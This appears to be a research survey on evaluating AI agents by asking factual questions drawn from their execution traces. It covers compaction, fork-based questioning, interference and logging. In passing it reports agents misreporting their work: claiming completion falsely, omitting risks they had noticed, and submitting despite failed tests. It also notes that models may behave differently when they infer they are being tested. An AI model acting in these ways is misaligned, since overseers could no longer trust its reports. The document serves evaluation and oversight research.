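# Evaluating AI agents with questions drawn from their execution traces

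## Agent traces and probe questions

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop, calling tools such as a command line or a web browser and reading the results. A long run leaves a detailed record, or trace. Evaluators can use the trace to write short factual questions, such as "Which test failed first?" or "Which file did the agent delete?" They can put these questions to the agent, to the memory system that serves it, or to a reader who has seen only the agent's reports. The method comes from an older way of scoring text summaries. Agents are usually scored on whether they got the task right, and this method measures things that score leaves out.

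### How an agent runs and what it leaves behind

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is a convenient example because *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes each step of its operation. A program around the model, called the harness, combines standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request into one text. The model reads this text and produces either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the text and sends the whole text back to the model. The loop ends when the model produces a final message.

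A model's context is the text it receives at a given step. Each request that Codex sends to the model is self-contained, so the model can use information from earlier steps only if it is in the context or in a file the agent can reopen. The context grows with every call, and every model has a maximum context length, called the context window, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). A single user request can trigger hundreds of tool calls and exhaust the window.

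Harnesses get around the limit by compaction, which replaces older context with a shorter version. In the common form, described by Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, the harness asks the model to summarise its work so far when the context reaches a threshold, usually 90 to 95 per cent of the window. It then discards the old text and continues from the summary. With the threshold at 160,000 tokens, the GPT models in their experiments went through 15 to 28 compactions per run on average. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) identifies two problems with this process. The summary is written before anyone knows what a later step will need from it, and each new summary starts from the previous one, so a lost detail stays lost unless the agent finds it again somewhere else.

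The sequence of steps that an agent takes is its trajectory, and the stored record of those steps is the trace. Many writers use the two words interchangeably; Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists both as synonyms for "transcript". The distinction is useful because a trace can contain less information than the run did. Codex, for instance, receives the model's reasoning as a short plain-text summary plus an encrypted block, so a saved exchange contains the commands and outputs but only an outline of the reasoning. A trace can also contain much more than the model's context. After a compaction, the complete log may still be on disk while the model works from a page of summary, and many probe questions rely on that difference.

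### What a pass or a fail leaves out

Most agent benchmarks record only whether a run passed or failed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, object that this discards the actions, tool calls and reasoning behind the result. An agent that fixes a bug may have understood it or copied the patch from the project's version history. An agent that fails because of a small syntax error gets the same score as one that deletes a whole branch of the code.

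Reading only the agent's last message can miss failures. In *BTS-AgentBench* (2026), a benchmark built from old telemetry logs, the final-answer part of the check found nothing wrong in 123 of 216 failed runs (57 per cent).

Forgetting is especially easy to miss because it may barely change an agent's score. Salle and colleagues tested agents on ProgramBench, where an agent must rebuild a program from a copy it can run but not read. The opening message contains three rules against cheating: no copying of the original, no internet access, and no solution that derives from the original or wraps it. On average, the summary was missing about one of these rules after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. Yet for the two models with million-token windows, benchmark scores hardly changed whether compaction came early or late, though an older model with a smaller window did lose points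 on one benchmark when it came early. The figures on lost rules come from only two ProgramBench tasks, and another language model judged which rules were missing, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain.

Forgetting can do harm even when it doesn't lower a benchmark score, as Salle and colleagues argue. A benchmark has a fixed goal, and the agent can reread its progress from files, but a rule given in the first message is recorded nowhere else. They found that in real sessions between users and coding agents, compaction drops instructions about how to work and what to leave alone around six times as often as it drops specifications of what to build. The score holds steady because it mostly depends on information that is easy to recover.

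A score also does not show what an agent noticed but did not report. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a compatibility risk in a web framework that appeared in one agent's working record but not in its reports. A score cannot distinguish an agent that misread its situation from one that read it correctly and chose badly, either. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) sets out to measure that difference.

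### What makes a question a probe question

Suppose an agent is repairing a program that reads dates. It edits the parser and runs the test suite at step 31, and a test named "leap year" fails. After another edit, all the tests pass at step 40. An evaluator could ask, "Which test failed when the agent first ran the suite after editing the parser?" This is a probe question, and it meets four conditions.

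A probe question is about the run recorded in the trace. A question about what test suites are for, or how leap years work, tests general knowledge that the model had before the run started.

The trace determines the answer to a probe question. If a question asks which test failed, and the output at step 31 contains the test's name, evaluators grade replies against that name. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule, requiring its question writers to support every answer with explicit and unambiguous evidence from the log. "Was the repair elegant?" fails this requirement. "Why did the agent start with the parser?" also fails, though less obviously. Even if the agent wrote down a reason, the trace establishes only that it wrote the reason, and the real cause may have been different.

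A good probe question asks only one thing. A reply to "Which test failed, and how did the agent fix it?" can be half right, and a grade of one half doesn't show which half was right.

Finally, a good probe question can't be answered without information from the run. If the task description already mentions a problem with leap years, a reader who never saw the trace could guess the name of the test, and the evaluator would learn little from a correct answer. Questions can meet this condition to different degrees. A random guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time, so open-ended questions usually meet it better.

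### Neighbouring methods

In interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, a "probe" is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. It can detect information inside the model even when the model never states it. A probe question, by contrast, doesn't require access to the model's internals and shows only what the model, or some other reader, can state when asked.

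A second related method is the overall review, in which a language model reads a whole trajectory and rates it against a rubric. Anthropic's examples for a customer-service agent include the assertion that the agent "showed empathy for customer's frustration". No line of the trace settles that, so the model has to form an opinion, and Anthropic advises developers to calibrate such graders against human experts. Someone grading a reply to a probe question only has to decide whether it matches the reference answer.

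Old runs can also supply new tasks. In *ProbeAgent* (2026), a "probe" is a new executable task that the system builds from a benchmark task the agent has failed. A reference solution must succeed on the new task, and doing nothing must fail. The agent starts the new task from scratch, so the result measures what it can do in another run, whereas a probe question is about a run that has already taken place.

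Researchers can also study trajectories without asking questions. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceProbe, which sorts every step of a coding run into one of nine types, such as file read, file write, search and command. It also labels each step's effect, for example whether an edit survived to the end or the agent later overwrote it. Fixed rules then identify patterns such as search loops and skipped verification, and another module aligns two runs to find where they diverge. In one pair of runs that both solved the same task, one agent took 10 steps with no failed actions, while the other took 49 steps with repeated failures and recoveries. Across 2,500 runs, the patterns were mainly signs that a task was hard, and search loops were the most stable of these signs. Shu and colleagues do not offer the patterns as explanations of single failures.

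Rules of this kind take little compute and give the same result every time. They can detect that an agent searched for the same thing five times, but checking whether the agent could afterwards say what the searches found requires asking it a question.

### The origin in summary scoring

Researchers who evaluate text summaries met a similar problem earlier. Their standard metric, ROUGE, counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary by a human writer, but two texts can share many words while conveying different facts. *QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) traces the use of question answering as an alternative to Clarke and Lapata, who proposed it in 2010 as a way for people to judge summaries. Later work automated the method.

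*Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric* (Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth, 2020) introduced a version called QAEval. It picks noun phrases out of the reference summary, and a language model writes a question to which each phrase is the answer. A second model answers the questions using only the candidate summary, with the option of returning nothing, and the score is the share it gets right. QuestEval doesn't need a human reference. It takes questions from the source document to test whether the summary left something out, and from the summary to test whether it asserts something the source does not support. On one standard collection of human ratings, QuestEval's average correlation with the raters was 0.335, which is still weak but much higher than the 0.118 for ROUGE with a single reference summary.

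QuestEval also weights the questions from the source by importance, since a short text cannot answer all of them. The same limit applies to a report on an agent's run. A report that answered every possible question would be about as long as the run itself, so not every unanswered question should count as a fault.

### From a run to a grade

Applied to an agent, the method has six steps.

1. Record the run. The harness, or a separate logger, stores the commands, their outputs and, where possible, the state of the files.
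2. Extract facts. A person, a program or a model goes through the trace and writes out single statements, each with a pointer to its evidence: at step 31 the leap-year test failed.
3. Write the questions. Each fact yields one question and one reference answer.
4. Check them. The evaluator removes questions that the full trace cannot answer, and questions that the task description alone gives away.
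5. Choose who answers, and what they may read. The choice lies between the agent itself and a reader, a separate model that sees only the text it receives.
6. Grade the replies. A program can compare strings; a judge, usually another language model, can accept a correct answer in different words.

In a simulated world, a program can take the facts directly from the simulator's state, so nobody has to extract them from text.

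An error at any step looks like a wrong answer. Deutsch and colleagues analyzed their own pipeline and found that the weak points were two late steps, answering the questions and comparing the answers. The choice of facts was good, with the questions covering 91 per cent of the content that human annotators had marked as worth checking in 20 reference summaries. String comparison can reject correct answers. Scialom and colleagues give the example of "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics", which name the same body but share no words, so a word-overlap score is zero.

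### Whose knowledge the answers measure

The same questions measure different things depending on the view, which is the part of the record that the answerer may see. *BTS-AgentBench* compares three views over 1,111 runs: the final response, all of the agent's responses, and the recorded tool calls with their results.

If a reader sees only the agent's messages to its user, the answers measure how well those messages report what happened. A wrong answer then suggests that a human supervisor with the same messages would also lack that fact. If the reader sees only a compacted summary, or whatever a memory system retrieves from its store, the answers measure how well the summary or memory system preserves information. A wrong answer may then mean that the fact was never recorded or that the search failed to retrieve it. Both measurements should be compared with the answers of a second reader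 who sees the complete trace. If that reader also answers incorrectly, the question is probably flawed.

The remaining thing to measure is the agent's own knowledge, meaning only what it can state correctly from its context at a given moment. Li and colleagues ask, for example, whether the last action succeeded, what the agent is carrying and whether the rules permit a certain move. The evaluator has to put these questions into the context of the model under study, where they could affect every later step. Evaluators therefore prefer to question a fork, a copy of the agent that they discard afterwards.

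## How questioning an agent can change its run

Interference is any change that measurement causes in an agent's behaviour. Psychologists call this problem measurement reactivity when it occurs in people. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) cites findings about people as precedents for its work on language models, including that people's answers depend on a question's wording and context and that reporting an emotion can change the emotional response.

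The effects of questioning are easier to control in an agent than in a person, who cannot be made to forget an interview. An agent's model starts each request afresh, so a question can affect later steps only through things outside the model, such as the context, the files, a memory store, the running tools, and the time or budget the exchange uses up. An evaluator can list these and can copy or restore most of them.

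### Routes from a question to a changed run

While the agent is repairing the date parser, the leap-year test fails at step 31. The evaluator interrupts right away to ask which test failed, and the agent names it and goes back to work.

The question and its answer stay in the context of every later request, and they can affect the run even if they are unrelated to the task. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave a model recorded coding sessions and scored, from 0 to 3, how closely its replies kept to the usual manner of an assistant. The average was 1.54 with nothing inserted, and between 1.90 and 2.16 after a short exchange about unit conversions, note headings or numbered lists. It rose to 2.91 when they inserted a formatting example and a reminder that the model was an AI assistant without preferences. This insertion was only about 78 tokens long, but its effect persisted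 as the session continued for up to 100 more assistant messages. These scores measure only manner, and a question about a failed test may have a much smaller effect.

A question also hints to the agent what matters. An agent asked "Does the new parser still accept two-digit years?" may infer that somebody cares about two-digit years and check whether the parser accepts them. Asking which test failed is more neutral, but it still singles out one line from a long test log.

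When an agent answers a question about its run, it briefly restates a fact from the log at the end of its context, where later steps can use it without going back to the log. The answer then serves as a note that the agent might never have made otherwise, and the note is false if the answer was wrong.

The agent may call a tool instead of answering from its context. If it reopens the log, the evaluator has measured its ability to look things up, and the run has gained a step. If it reruns the test suite, it may also leave new files behind. Sometimes the agent skips the question and continues the task. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) reports many cases in which a model called a tool when its instructions required a status report.

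Questions also take up space in the agent's context. Fifty exchanges of 400 tokens each add 20,000 tokens, an eighth of the 160,000-token threshold that Salle and colleagues used in their compaction experiments. Compaction then happens earlier in the work, and the summary may keep the evaluator's questions instead of something else. A question about one of the user's rules, asked just before the model writes the summary, could also draw attention to that rule and keep it from being left out.

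Some agents keep notes or a memory store that survives the session. If the questions and answers are saved there, the agent may retrieve them days later in another task, so the questioning can also change runs that nobody was measuring.

Finally, a question can reveal to a model that it is being tested, because few users interrupt a repair every three steps to ask what just happened. A model that infers this may work more carefully or follow its rules more closely than it otherwise would. The last three routes follow from how agents work, but direct measurements of how much probe questions change a run through them are hard to find.

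### What direct measurements have found

*Theory of Code Space* (Sapunov, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. An agent explores an unfamiliar, computer-generated codebase of 27 to 30 modules and may take 20 actions, such as opening a file or searching. After every third action, the harness asks it for a structured map of the architecture that lists the components, the dependencies between them and the design rules the code obeys. These requests do not count against the 20 actions, so Sapunov writes that measurement "does not interfere with exploration strategy".

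His own comparison gives reason to doubt this. He ran two models in three ways: with earlier maps left in the context, with no map requested until the end, and with maps requested along the way but then removed by the harness. He scored the final maps by F1, which combines precision (the share of listed items that are correct) and recall (the share of true items that are listed) into a number from 0 to 1.

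| Model and part of the map | Earlier maps kept | Final map only | Earlier maps removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, dependencies | 0.676 | 0.538 | 0.464 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, design rules | 0.739 | 0.570 | 0.447 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, dependencies | 0.469 | 0.480 | 0.401 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, design rules | 0.516 | 0.273 | 0.481 |

Eliciting the agents' beliefs changed their measured performance. With its earlier maps in view, GPT-5.3-Codex scored almost 14 points higher on dependencies than when it drew only a final map. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not improve on dependencies but gained 24 points on design rules.

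It is less clear how far this shows interference with the work itself, because the score rates the last map, and a model that can see its earlier maps can copy from them without exploring differently. There is one example of a change in exploration. On one codebase, a more structured request exposed gaps in GPT-5.3-Codex's map; the agent then opened four additional modules, and its score rose from 0.392 to 0.636. Sapunov concludes from such cases that these requests are active interventions.

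The low scores in the table's last column are odd, because if the harness removes the whole exchange, the model's next input is the same as if nobody had asked. Sapunov attributes the scores to the effort of producing structured output that the model can't use afterwards, but that effort can't carry over if the exchange is gone. Either part of the exchange stayed in the context, perhaps the request itself, or the difference is noise. Noise is plausible because each figure averages single runs on three codebases, and the dependency scores in GPT-5.3-Codex's final-map-only runs spread by 0.127 either side of the average.

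In a second comparison, by Wang and colleagues, agents that had to mark their progress had a task completion rate 13.0 percentage points lower than agents that did not (95 per cent interval 7.1 to 19.4). The comparison covered 12 scenarios and eight models, with six repetitions. However, the two groups also had different rules for ending a run. In the marker group, 22.7 per cent of runs stopped because a marker was missing, so the lower completion rate may come partly from the stopping rule and partly from the reporting. Wang and colleagues therefore present the result as a contrast between whole configurations.

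This evidence is weak. Neither experiment compares runs with and without a single short factual question, the comparison that evaluators who use probe questions need most.

### Non-interference as equality of distributions

Agents seldom take the same path twice, even from the same starting point, because models usually sample their output at random. A difference between one questioned run and one unquestioned run therefore proves nothing, and the requirement has to concern distributions. Let τ be a trajectory from which the evaluator's questions and the replies to them have been deleted. Let P₀(τ) be the probability of that trajectory without the measurement and P₁(τ) its probability with it. The measurement does not interfere if

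P₁(τ) = P₀(τ) for every trajectory τ.

The condition is strict because it covers the order in which the agent opens files and the number of times it runs the tests, as well as the final result. If it holds, success rates are the same with and without questions, but they can also be the same when it doesn't hold. For example, questions might make an agent reread its instructions before every edit, which prevents some failures but causes others by using up the budget. The success rate could stay at 50 per cent even though almost every trajectory had become more or less likely.

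Success rates are still the easiest thing to compare, but detecting small effects with them takes many runs. With n runs in each arm and a success rate of p in both, the standard error of the difference is √(2p(1 − p)/n). For 100 runs per arm and p = 0.5, the standard error is about 0.071, which gives a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 1.96 × 0.071, or about 14 percentage points. An evaluator who sees exactly 50 successes in each arm therefore can't rule out that the questions lowered or raised the agent's success rate by 13 points. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 5 points takes about 770 runs per arm, and plus or minus 2 points takes about 4,800. Few evaluators could afford that many runs with agents that work for hours on each task.

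Failing to find a difference does not show that a question is harmless. To show that, an evaluator should decide beforehand how large a change would be tolerable, then check that the whole interval for the measured change lies inside that margin. Ding and colleagues used such a margin when they asked whether compaction alters a model's manner. They set it at 0.08 points on their 3-point scale and found a mean change of −0.03.

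A more sensitive test starts both arms from the same checkpoint. The evaluator saves the state at step 31, continues the run many times with the exchange in the context and many times without it, and compares the next few actions, such as editing the parser, rereading the log or rerunning the suite. The shared first 31 steps add no variation between the arms, and any effect of a hint or a rehearsed fact is likely to be strongest soon after the question. A third arm with an irrelevant question of the same length would separate the effect of the content from the effect of the interruption. This arm is worth including because exchanges about unit conversions moved the scores in the ContextEcho experiment. Comparing only the next few actions will miss slow effects, such as an earlier compaction.

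Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026), in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, ran continuations from saved points in this way for a different purpose. They replaced one user message in simulated customer-service conversations and let the conversation continue. Larger changes to the message went with larger changes in what followed. Over 1,200 continuations, the average similarity to the original ending was 0.743 with the most altered of three candidate messages and 0.849 with the least altered. Two continuations from an unchanged message would also differ somewhat, so the order of these figures is more informative than their level.

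### Three places to put a question

An evaluator can ask in the live run, ask a fork, or wait until the run is over before writing and asking the question.

Asking during the live run is the simplest option because it needs no copying. The reply comes from the agent in its current state, with its tools and files. Asking live is also the only option when the replies are meant to help the run, as with progress reports that a user or the harness relies on. Those reports are part of the system under study, so their influence doesn't contaminate the results. When the replies are only for measurement, the live run is the worst place to ask, because questioning can affect the run in all the ways described above and each reply can influence the next.

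Questioning a copy of the agent forked at step 31 keeps the questions from affecting the original run in these ways, provided that nothing the copy does can reach the original. The two distributions are then equal by construction, so evaluators don't need thousands of runs to show that they match. They do need to check the isolation, for example by comparing the original's context and files before and after the fork answers. In CTXGAP, a study of what agents leave out of their reports, forks reached 93.6 per cent accuracy.

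If the evaluator waits until the end, it does nothing during the run except log it, and the question can draw on the whole trace, including the leap-year failure that the agent fixed by step 40. But the finished agent can show only what it still knows at the end, perhaps after several compactions, and that may differ a great deal from what it knew at step 31. A separate reader can show only what the text contains. A saved checkpoint solves this, because the evaluator can write the question after the run and put it to a copy of the agent restored from step 31. This works only if the harness stored the exact context and the same version of the model is still available. Even with a checkpoint, the evaluator can change the run by announcing in the agent's instructions that questions will follow.

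### The fork in ContextEcho

Ding and colleagues call their version of the fork "snapshot-then-probe". They wanted to know whether long coding sessions change a model's manner, and they saw that if they asked questions inside the session, they couldn't separate that change from the effect of asking. They mainly used one donated recording of a session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The session has 1,242 user turns, 9,643 agent steps and six compactions.

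They chose 12 positions in the recording, including points before and after compactions. For each question, they copy the conversation up to that position and append a line asking the model to set the coding task aside, followed by the question. They record the reply and discard the copy, so no question or reply enters the context of another. They ask the same 25 questions at every position, in five groups: identity, experience, preferences, the relationship with the user, and the model's view of itself as a coder.

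A long context might change the replies whatever it contains. To control for this, Ding and colleagues ask each question a second time after filler text in the style of "lorem ipsum", with the same number of characters and the same pattern of turns. With 25 questions, 12 positions and two versions of the context, each model gives 600 replies. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, sees only the question and the reply and scores how assistant-like the reply is, from 0 to 3. For model M at step t, with a set P of questions, the drift gap is

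Δ(t, M) = (1/|P|) Σ [F(t, p) − R(t, p)],

where the sum runs over the questions p in P, F is the average score after filler and R is the average score after the real session. A positive gap means that the real session moved the model away from its usual manner. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the session on the five questions about coding, a gap of 0.83. Asked at one position for its favourite programming language, a model disclaimed any preference after the filler and chose Python after the session.

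On those five questions, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Neither the developer nor the presence of extended reasoning predicted the size of the gap. The gap often appeared at the earliest position and did not grow steadily. Compaction did not reliably remove it.

When Ding and colleagues extended the study to 57 sessions, the size of the gap depended on the judge. The main judge gave an average gap of 0.165, but the averages of five judges differed even in sign, and pooled they came to about 1 per cent of the scale. The order of the models was more stable, with some drifting more than others whichever judge did the scoring. The four Anthropic models also broke an instruction to return one bare command line more often after the coding session, which supports a real effect without relying on a judge. Shuffled sessions and unrelated sessions had similar effects on manner, so the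 gap reflects real coding work in general and can't be traced to the history of one session.

None of ContextEcho's 25 questions is a probe question. No trace contains the reference answer to "What's your favorite programming language and why?", and the score measures manner instead of correctness. ContextEcho contributes the fork and the matched control. The fork is limited because it only sends a model a stretch of recorded text, with no live workspace, and most of the 23 models were continuing a session that a different model had produced. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the whole panel for drift in each model's own sessions.

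### Checkpoints in The Unreliable Progress Bar

Wang and colleagues ask the agent how far along the task is, a question that has a reference answer. They ask it in two settings, one that adds the agent's answers to the live run and one that keeps them separate.

The live setting uses τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer with telecom or retail problems. Wang and colleagues added an instruction to end every message to the customer with one of four tags: still gathering information, ready to act, changes made but work unfinished, or completed. To find the correct tag for a message, they replay the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and read its state. The replay doesn't affect the original run, but the tagging can, because the instruction and every earlier tag stay in the agent's context.

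Of the 11 models that completed the full set of telecom tasks, seven gave a tag almost every time it was due and four usually left it out. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 tagged at least 87 per cent of their messages correctly before acting and after finishing, but only 6 to 12 per cent while the work was under way. Most of the wrong tags in mid-task, in the models that did worst there, named a stage that the task had already left. Some newer models had the opposite weakness. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 were right 74 to 100 per cent of the time in mid-task but only 48 to 64 per cent at completion, where they tended to report an earlier stage. (The Astra figures depend on removing a wrapper that it put around its replies. Under the strict rules for reading tags, it scored zero throughout.)

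The mistakes also clustered within runs. In the three models with the sharpest mid-task decline, 44 to 67 per cent of the runs with at least two mid-task reports got all of them wrong. A model that sees its own earlier tag may well repeat it, in which case one measurement would be interfering with the next. But these runs were concentrated in tasks with several faults, so difficulty could also explain the clustering. The two explanations can't be separated with the live design.

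The other setting, StageIF, removes the dependence between reports. Wang and colleagues wrote 12 scenarios about scheduling and customer support and cut each at five checkpoints. The agent should give a report at four of them and call a tool without reporting at the fifth. The history before each checkpoint is a fixed script, so a model's reply at one checkpoint never appears in the input for another. A program determines the correct value before it processes the model's reply. This setting is less realistic because the agent has to report on work that it didn't do.

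Six of the seven models in the main comparison had reporting success rates 29 to 89 percentage points higher at the final checkpoint than earlier. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B succeeded 97.9 per cent of the time once the task was finished, but 1.2 per cent of the time when it was ready to act. Wrong values caused only a small part of the lower success at earlier checkpoints. More often, the model left the report out or called a tool instead. Stating the true stage in the prompt did not generally close the gap, so ignorance of the stage can't be the main explanation. Counting every failed reply as missing knowledge would have badly misread these results. Absent, malformed and false answers to probe questions likewise need separate counts.

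An agent's reports could also change while the facts stayed the same. When Wang and colleagues removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system, false claims of completion rose from 6.2 to 64.4 per cent.

### Copying the workspace as well as the context

Forking an agent by copying just its context doesn't interfere with the original run if the copy can only reply. If the copy can also use tools, it can interfere, because it shares a workspace with the original. For example, a copy asked which test failed may rerun the test suite, overwrite a log or restart a server that the original is using.

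A full fork therefore has to include the environment. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts to copy as the running processes and their threads, memory, the file system and the network state. Docker, which many agent harnesses use to isolate their tools, cannot clone a running container, so the evaluator has to stop it, save the files and start again, losing whatever the programs held in memory. Some other sandboxes also save the files but not the live processes. Saving only the files may be enough for the date parser, since a test suite starts afresh each time, but not for an agent in the middle of a debugging session or a simulation.

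TimeTravelContainer clones the whole running environment. The original and the clone share memory and files, and each gets its own copy of a part only when it writes to that part. In a chip-design program, this cut cloning time from 86.5 seconds to about one second. Guo and colleagues built it to let agents try several options in parallel, but questioning a fork requires the same separation from the original run.

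Forking a run is easier in a simulated environment. Before each user turn, Nakash and colleagues' system saves the conversation, the states of the agent and tools, the simulated user's context and the random seed, and it can resume from any of these points. A real deployment has parts that no sandbox can duplicate, such as a customer's mailbox or a company's live database. The evaluator has to block the fork's access to these parts or simulate them.

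A simpler option is to stop the forked copy of the agent from using tools, which also ensures that it answers from its context and not from a fresh look at the files. The tool descriptions are part of the text the model reads, so deleting them would change the copy's input. Leaving them in place and refusing to execute any calls keeps the copy closer to the original agent.

### The wording still shapes the reply

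Even a perfect fork protects only the original run from the effects of a question. The question still changes the copy's state before the copy answers.

Martorell and Bianchi measured how questions shift the internal states of eight small open models during chat conversations. They tracked four states, including wellbeing and interest, with linear readings of the model's activations. At each turn they asked the model to rate one of these states from 0 to 9, then left the question and rating out of the rest of the conversation, so the question was in effect asked on a fork. They compared the reading at the start of the reply to the question with the reading at the start of the reply to the real next message. The two typically differed by 3.1 standard deviations. A neutral question about the length of the previous reply shifted the readings just as much. The model's ratings followed its state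 after the question much more closely than its state before it.

These were chat models of at most 27 billion parameters, and the questions concerned feelings. A probe question about a failed test is more reliable, because its reference answer is in the trace and doesn't depend on the model's state. Ding and colleagues found almost no drift on plainly factual control questions in nearly all their models. But wording can affect whether a model reports a fact it has. In Sapunov's study, every model scored zero on design rules under an early version of the request. Once the request defined the fields and gave worked examples, the three best models scored 0.52 to 0.78 on a more lenient comparison. Another revision raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's dependency score by 0.141 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by only 0.012, so rewording a request can even change how models rank.

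Wording can also reveal the answer. "Was it the leap-year test that failed?" supplies the name that the evaluator wanted the agent to produce. A series of questions to one fork can do the same, since the third question may contain the answer to the first. Putting each question to its own fork, in more than one wording, prevents questions from revealing each other's answers and shows how much the wording matters. With 25 questions and 12 positions, a single wording of each question requires 300 forks. These take less computation than their number suggests, because all the forks from one position begin with exactly the same text, and a model server that stores its computation for that text can reuse it for each fork.

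## Recording commands, outputs and file state

Questioning a fork of an agent's run doesn't affect the original run, but the reference answers still have to come from the original run's trace. If the trace doesn't include the test output from step 31, for example, evaluators can't later write a fair question about which test failed. They therefore have to decide what to record before they know what they will ask.

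### What a trace needs to contain

The table lists what a trace should contain and, for each item, a question about the date-parser run that has no definite answer without that item.

| Recorded item | Question that depends on it |
|---|---|
| Exact context sent with each model call | Did the context include the user's rule about old date formats when the agent edited the parser? |
| Each command, with its arguments and folder | Did the agent run the whole test suite at step 31, or only the parser's tests? |
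| Full output, including error messages | Which test failed? |
| Exit status, the number a program returns to signal success or failure | Did a command that printed nothing succeed? |
| Start time, end time and order | Had the agent saved its edit before the tests started? |
| File contents or hashes, before and after | What did the parser contain when the leap-year test failed? |
| Compaction events, with the text before and after | Was the name of the failed test still in the context at step 60? |

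The visible conversation is a poor substitute for the exact context because harnesses add text that an ordinary transcript may omit. In *Delivery, Not Storage*, Saha (2026) used Claude Code's harness to insert stored notes into the context at several points. The transcript recorded the notes inserted at the start of a session but not those inserted with a user's prompt or just before a tool call, so Saha needed a separate audit log to establish what the model had received.

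Small additions like these can change what an agent does. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) gave six models fixed search results about the 2026 US midterm elections and, in some runs, a one-sentence memory naming a publisher the user liked to read. The memory, which reached the model in a hidden message, raised the share of answers that cited this publisher among their first three sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. Someone who saw only the question and the answer could not have explained the difference.

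For outputs, a trace should hold both what the command printed and what the harness passed on to the model, since many harnesses shorten long outputs. *Dude, Where's My State?* (Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) examined runs of mini-SWE-agent, a small coding agent whose harness keeps only the first and last 5,000 characters of a long output. If the leap-year failure falls in the omitted middle, the agent never saw the name, and a question asking for it tests only guessing. Of 67,074 runs of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, 31 per cent contained at least one shortened view of a file.

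Truncated output can also leave the evaluator without an answer. Mehrotra and colleagues searched 72,562 traces for agents that submitted their work after an explicit test failure. Only three candidates remained after they excluded infrastructure failures. They confirmed two but could not confirm the third because its output was truncated.

A recorded exit status can be misleading. Agents often pipe test output through a program that shows only the last few lines. By default, most shells then return that program's exit status instead of the test command's, so the trace can show success for a failed test run.

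A command's start and end should be logged as separate entries. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a case in which a system sends out an action that takes effect, but the result never reaches storage. If the log has a start entry and no end entry, the evaluator can see that the outcome is unknown and leave out questions about it. If the log held only completed commands, the evaluator could wrongly conclude that the agent never acted.

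A file hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Hashes take little space and reveal changes that no agent made on purpose. In Saha's runs on Apache Camel, a large Java project, the hash check on the acceptance test failed every time because the project's build formatter had re-wrapped two lines of comments. The transcripts showed that the agent had never edited the file, so a log of its edits would have led to the wrong answer to "Did the test file change during the run?" Comparing hashes leads to the right answer, but identifying what changed requires the stored contents.

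If a trace doesn't record compaction events, evaluators can't tell what the agent still had in its context. The OpenHands exports contain neither the prompt for each model call nor any marker of a summary, so Mehrotra and colleagues could not rule out that the harness had condensed the history. CoderForge, another collection of 500 runs, recorded the size of each prompt, which never fell during a run. This is evidence against silent compaction in those runs.

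*What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) formally requires, for its analysis, that the agent's state at any step follow entirely from the task and the recorded steps before it. Compaction breaks this requirement if the log doesn't show what the harness dropped. Storing each new summary in the trace avoids the problem, because the evaluator can rebuild the shortened context from it.

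### Where to capture the record

The harness is the natural place to record a run, since it builds every context and dispatches every tool call. Hagar's audit framework, TRACE, shows how to do this passively. It uses Pi, an open-source harness that lets extensions run their own code at fixed points in the loop: before a turn, before each model call, and when the request to the model's provider is complete but not yet sent. TRACE's logger is one of these extensions. It stores

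- the system prompt and the complete context before each model call;
- the request in the form that goes to the provider;
- every tool definition and tool call;
- the selection, wording, insertion and modification of each stored memory;
- changes to files in the workspace.

TRACE does not expose the logger to the agent. Each run has its own process and a fresh temporary workspace, so leftovers from one run can't affect the next. TRACE also uses a fixed version of Pi and stops it from loading instruction files or extensions on the researcher's machine. It records the model name the researcher requested and the name the provider reports, since the model behind a name can change.

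TRACE's logger is passive because it only reads, so it could break the non-interference condition mainly by using time and computing resources. An extension that the agent can't see isn't necessarily passive. For example, Saha used similar hooks in Claude Code to insert text into the context.

A logger can also attach to the code of the agent framework. *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents A²E, which records each operation as a span, an entry with a start, an end, a status and a link to the operation that started it. If an agent starts sub-agents, these links can show which of them ran a command. The alternative is a proxy, a program that sits between the harness and the model's provider and copies the traffic. Wang and colleagues warn that using a proxy may change the model's generation settings or the path that calls take.

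A harness log does not record what happens inside a tool call. When the agent runs a build script, the log contains only the command and its output, although the script may start dozens of programs and rewrite hundreds of files.

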